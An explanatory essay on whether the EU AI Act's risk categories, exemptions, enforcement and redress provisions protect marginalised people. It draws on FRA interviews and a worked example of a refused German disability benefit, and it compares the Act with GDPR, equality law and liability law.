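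## Do the Act's risk categories, enforcement and redress protect marginalised people?

If a benefits office or an employer uses software to help decide to turn someone down, most of the AI Act's protections for that person depend on whether the software is on the high-risk list. If it isn't, the Act doesn't require anyone to assess the software's effect on the person's rights, and it doesn't give them a right to an explanation.

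EDRi and nine other groups drafted *An EU Artificial Intelligence Act for Fundamental Rights* (2021) in response to the Commission's proposal. The statement calls the risk-based approach "dysfunctional" because a system's risk depends partly on where and how someone uses it, which legislators cannot fully know in advance. It had the backing of 114 organisations according to its text, and 119 besides EDRi according to the launch notice, EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021), probably because some joined late.

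Their proposal was milder than the word "dysfunctional" suggests. The organisations wanted to keep the risk categories but let the Commission add bans and high-risk areas without a new law. They mostly did not get this. The Commission can add uses to the high-risk list only within the eight existing areas, and a new ban still requires legislation, as this year's ban on AI-generated intimate images did. The final list includes life and health insurance, but healthcare did not get its own area.

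The ban on racial discrimination applies whatever technology is used, so defenders of the Act can argue that nobody's rights depend on its list of high-risk uses. The list determines who has to test a system, keep records and explain decisions. The argument is fair in law, but rights are harder to enforce in practice when a system is not on the list, because someone who suspects discrimination usually needs those records to prove it.

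### How a provider leaves the high-risk category

A provider can take an Annex III system out of the high-risk category if it judges that the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 6(3), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, the system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a human has already completed.
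- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

None of these exemptions applies if the system profiles people. Software that scores a jobseeker or a benefit claimant from their personal data should therefore stay in the high-risk category. Systems that transcribe, sort or summarise are the most likely to leave it.

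No authority has to approve the provider's conclusion, though an authority can ask to see the documented reasoning. The original Act required the provider to enter the system in the EU register with a short summary of its reasons. The Digital Omnibus kept the registration requirement but removed the summary, so the public can see which condition a provider relies on but not why.

The fourth condition is the loosest. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), gives the example of software that infers where asylum seekers come from by analysing their speech. A provider might call this preparatory, since an official decides the claim. But if the software misjudges a dialect and nobody corrects it, the applicant appears to be lying. According to FRA, the European Parliament's Legal Service raised concerns about the exemption and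 providers' self-assessment in 2023, as did the legal scholar Sandra Wachter in 2024.

The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on classification by February 2026, but it published a draft, the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), in May. The draft corrects the common misunderstanding that human involvement alone takes a system off the high-risk list, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The Commission can also delete any of the four conditions if "concrete and reliable evidence" shows that this is necessary to protect people. The register would be an obvious source of such evidence, which makes the loss of the summaries more serious.

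### What providers and deployers told FRA

FRA's study is based on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts, held between summer 2024 and early 2025. The interviews covered systems used in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. FRA also spoke to 18 members of the public.

People sometimes classified the same system differently. One interviewee thought a system was not high-risk because it processed no personal data, and another because safeguards had already dealt with the risks, but neither is a test in the Act. Others pointed out that a human made the final decision, but under the Commission's draft that is not enough on its own to rule out high risk.

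None of the providers and deployers of potentially high-risk systems assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They mostly looked at data protection, technical performance and business or legal risk, and some tested for bias. Nobody interviewed about public benefits mentioned the right to social security, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence. Awareness of discrimination had grown since FRA's previous study in 2020, but had not necessarily led to better assessments.

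An assessment can miss the group most at risk. A deployer of software that rates prisoners' risk of violence or reoffending said two audits had found no bias in the variables the software used. But an expert told FRA that the software appeared to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk ratings, although it rated foreign prisoners lower than nationals. Both accounts could be true if ethnicity was not one of the variables.

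The interviews suggest that many organisations would misclassify their systems without help. In an earlier review, which FRA cites, the German initiative appliedAI could not clearly classify 40% of more than 100 business systems, even before legislators added the Article 6(3) exemption. However, 38 interviews cannot establish how common these problems are. They also took place before the high-risk duties applied and before the Commission had issued guidance, so they cannot show that the Act has failed.

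### What the campaigners got

The 2021 statement called for duties on deployers and rights for the people affected. The table compares its main demands on these points with the final Act.

| Demand in 2021 | Final Act |
|---|---|
| All deployers assess the effect on rights before using a high-risk system | Article 27 requires this of public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers |
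| Deployers publish the results | Public authorities register a summary, which is not public in policing and migration |
| An explanation of any decision made with the help of an AI system the Act covers | Article 86 covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rest on most Annex III systems |
| Complaints by public interest groups that trigger an investigation | Article 85 lets anyone complain, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account |
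| A right not to be subject to banned or non-compliant systems, with a remedy in court | No equivalent |

The campaigners gained a complaint procedure and a right to an explanation, neither of which was in the Commission's original proposal. The biggest gap is in Article 27, which leaves out ordinary private employers even though employment is on the high-risk list.

Article 77 partly makes up for the weak complaint procedure by giving equality bodies access to companies' documents. In some cases these bodies can also request technical tests of a system, and they can use both powers on behalf of someone who could never afford an expert. The market surveillance authority now handles their requests for documents and must grant access "without undue delay", according to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

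Enforcement depends on having enough staff. In 2021 the Commission expected each country to need between 1 and 25 full-time posts for supervision, which the campaigners called "clearly insufficient". In 2025 FRA warned that the bodies responsible for fundamental rights may lack the resources for their new tasks.

### A refused benefit, step by step

Suppose a woman in Germany applies for a disability benefit. Software reads her medical data and classifies her as able to work, and a caseworker accepts the result and refuses the claim. FRA studied a roughly similar system. One person who worked on it told FRA that a human makes the decision, but that this human arguably might just press a button and accept the AI's suggestion.

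If the refusal comes in 2028 and the system is new, the system is high-risk, because Annex III covers software that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, as McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* sets out. The provider cannot use the Article 6(3) exemption, since evaluating someone's health from personal data is profiling.

Before using the system, the agency should have carried out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The assessment has to describe how and how often the agency will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm it could do them, who will oversee it, and what happens if things go wrong. The agency sends the results to the market surveillance authority, which does not have to approve them. The applicant can read the summary in the EU database, but it concerns the system in general, so she won't learn from it why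 she was refused.

The agency must also tell her that it uses the software. She can then ask the agency for an explanation under Article 86, which entitles her to learn the software's role and the main elements of the decision. She might discover that the software gave no weight to a condition that comes and goes. Article 86 does not entitle her to the software's code or to figures on how it treats other applicants, and it sets no deadline for the agency's answer.

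A claimant who thinks the agency or the provider has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, which can investigate, order corrections or have the system withdrawn. If the provider built the software on its own general-purpose model, which a claimant can hardly be expected to know, the Commission's AI Office supervises the provider, while the national authority remains responsible for the agency.

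She could also take the case to an equality body, which might ask for the documents and look for a pattern across many refusals. This is probably her best chance to show that the software treats people like her worse than others.

None of these steps gets her the benefit, because the market surveillance authority deals with the product, and only the agency or a court can change the decision. In Germany she normally has one month to object to a refusal, so she should object first and use the explanation as evidence if it comes.

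Today she would have even less protection, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet. If the agency already uses the software when the rules start to apply, and its design does not change significantly after that, she may have to wait until August 2030 for these protections, probably including Article 86.

### What data protection, equality and liability law add

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, already lets the applicant see the data that the agency holds about her and have errors corrected. It also restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are based solely on automated processing, though national law can permit them with safeguards.

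This protection may still apply if the caseworker approved the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. In 2025, in a case about an Austrian credit check, the court held that people subject to such decisions must receive an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. The applicant's case would therefore be stronger if the caseworker merely approved the software's output than if they really reviewed the file. Article 86 adds most when the caseworker did review the file, because it covers decisions that a human made on the basis of the software's output.

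The GDPR is also stronger than the AI Act on enforcement. People can take a data protection authority to court if it does not deal with their complaint, and they can claim compensation for harm that a breach of the regulation caused them.

EU equality law protects her unevenly. The Racial Equality Directive covers social security, and a separate directive covers sex discrimination in state benefit schemes. But the directive on disability, age, religion and sexual orientation applies only to work, so she would depend mainly on national law for protection against disability discrimination.

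Where the directives apply, a claimant only has to present facts that suggest discrimination, and the other side must then show that there was none. Someone with a single refusal letter may still struggle to present such facts without data on other applicants.

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people harmed by AI systems claim damages. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault caused the harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claimants now rely on national rules, which usually require them to prove fault and causation.

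The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which explicitly covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault, but only when a defect causes death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. According to its preamble, discrimination and purely financial loss do not by themselves create liability. A wrongly refused benefit is a purely financial loss unless the refusal also makes the applicant ill.

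### Several forms of discrimination at once

A system can treat women and Black people almost fairly on average and still treat Black women badly. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs through a hiring tool: 450 white men, 450 white women, 50 Black men and 50 Black women. The tool invites half of the white applicants to an interview, 60% of the Black men and 20% of the Black women. Overall, it invites 51% of men and 47% of women, and 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. Testing for sex and race separately would miss that Black women have less than half the chance of any other group.

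The Act requires a provider to check its data for bias and allows it to use sensitive data to do so. The provider can therefore test for bias against people with particular combinations of characteristics, but the Act does not specify which combinations it must test. A provider that checks sex and ethnicity separately might believe it has done enough.

EU equality law gives the Act little basis for addressing discrimination on combined grounds. In 2016 the Court of Justice ruled on a case brought by David Parris, a lecturer in Dublin. His pension scheme would pay a surviving partner only if the couple had married or entered a civil partnership before he turned 60, but Ireland did not allow him to do either with his male partner until he was 64. The court found no discrimination on grounds of age or sexual orientation taken separately, and held that combining the two could not create a new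 category of discrimination. EU pay transparency law has since recognised discrimination on combined grounds, but only in relation to pay.

The AI Act's wording is broader than the ruling because it also covers biases that harm fundamental rights without breaching equality law. A regulator could therefore require combined tests, and the technical standards could set out how to do them, but it is unclear whether either will happen.

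Even a company that is allowed to use data on ethnicity may not have any. One provider told FRA that it used nationality as a stand-in because CVs rarely state ethnicity, but that test would count a Black German as simply German. Small groups are also hard to test. A large gap is visible among 50 Black women, but if three of them are also disabled, the results for those three could be due to chance.

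Tests can show that software makes more mistakes about disabled migrant women, and the provider can then try to fix it. But even perfect tests cannot determine whether the benefit's rules are fair to those women, or whether an agency should score them at all.

### Is the Act too weak or too broad?

Joanna Bryson, professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, defends the Act. She regards AI as a product, and argues that the law can therefore require its makers to document their work and answer for the results, as it does with other manufacturers. In a 2022 essay for WIRED, she argued for a broad definition of AI, because a narrow one would let some systems escape oversight.

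FRA's interviews support Stefflbauer's view on the Act's definition of AI. One provider of employment software warned that companies might switch to regression, an older statistical method, and say they "do not do AI", although such tools can be just as harmful. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some uses of established methods, and FRA wants authorities to interpret the definition broadly.

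The benefit example also partly supports treating AI as a product, because without the provider's duties an equality body would have no technical documentation to request. But the provider owes most of these duties to regulators and customers, and the person the software assessed can enforce very few of them.

Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission official who responded to Stefflbauer's panel in 2019, helped draft the Act and has since said that it goes further than necessary. Its implementation partly supports his view. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Experts also told FRA that uncertainty about classification could make organisations reluctant to use high-risk AI, but other interviewees said that the Act helps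 providers build better systems and compete on equal terms.

Late standards and unclear categories are good reasons to clarify the Act's duties, but weaker reasons to reduce them. If legislators took benefits software off the high-risk list, agencies would no longer have to carry out an impact assessment. Benefit applicants would also lose their right to an explanation under Article 86, and the GDPR would give them a comparable right only if the software had in effect made the decision.
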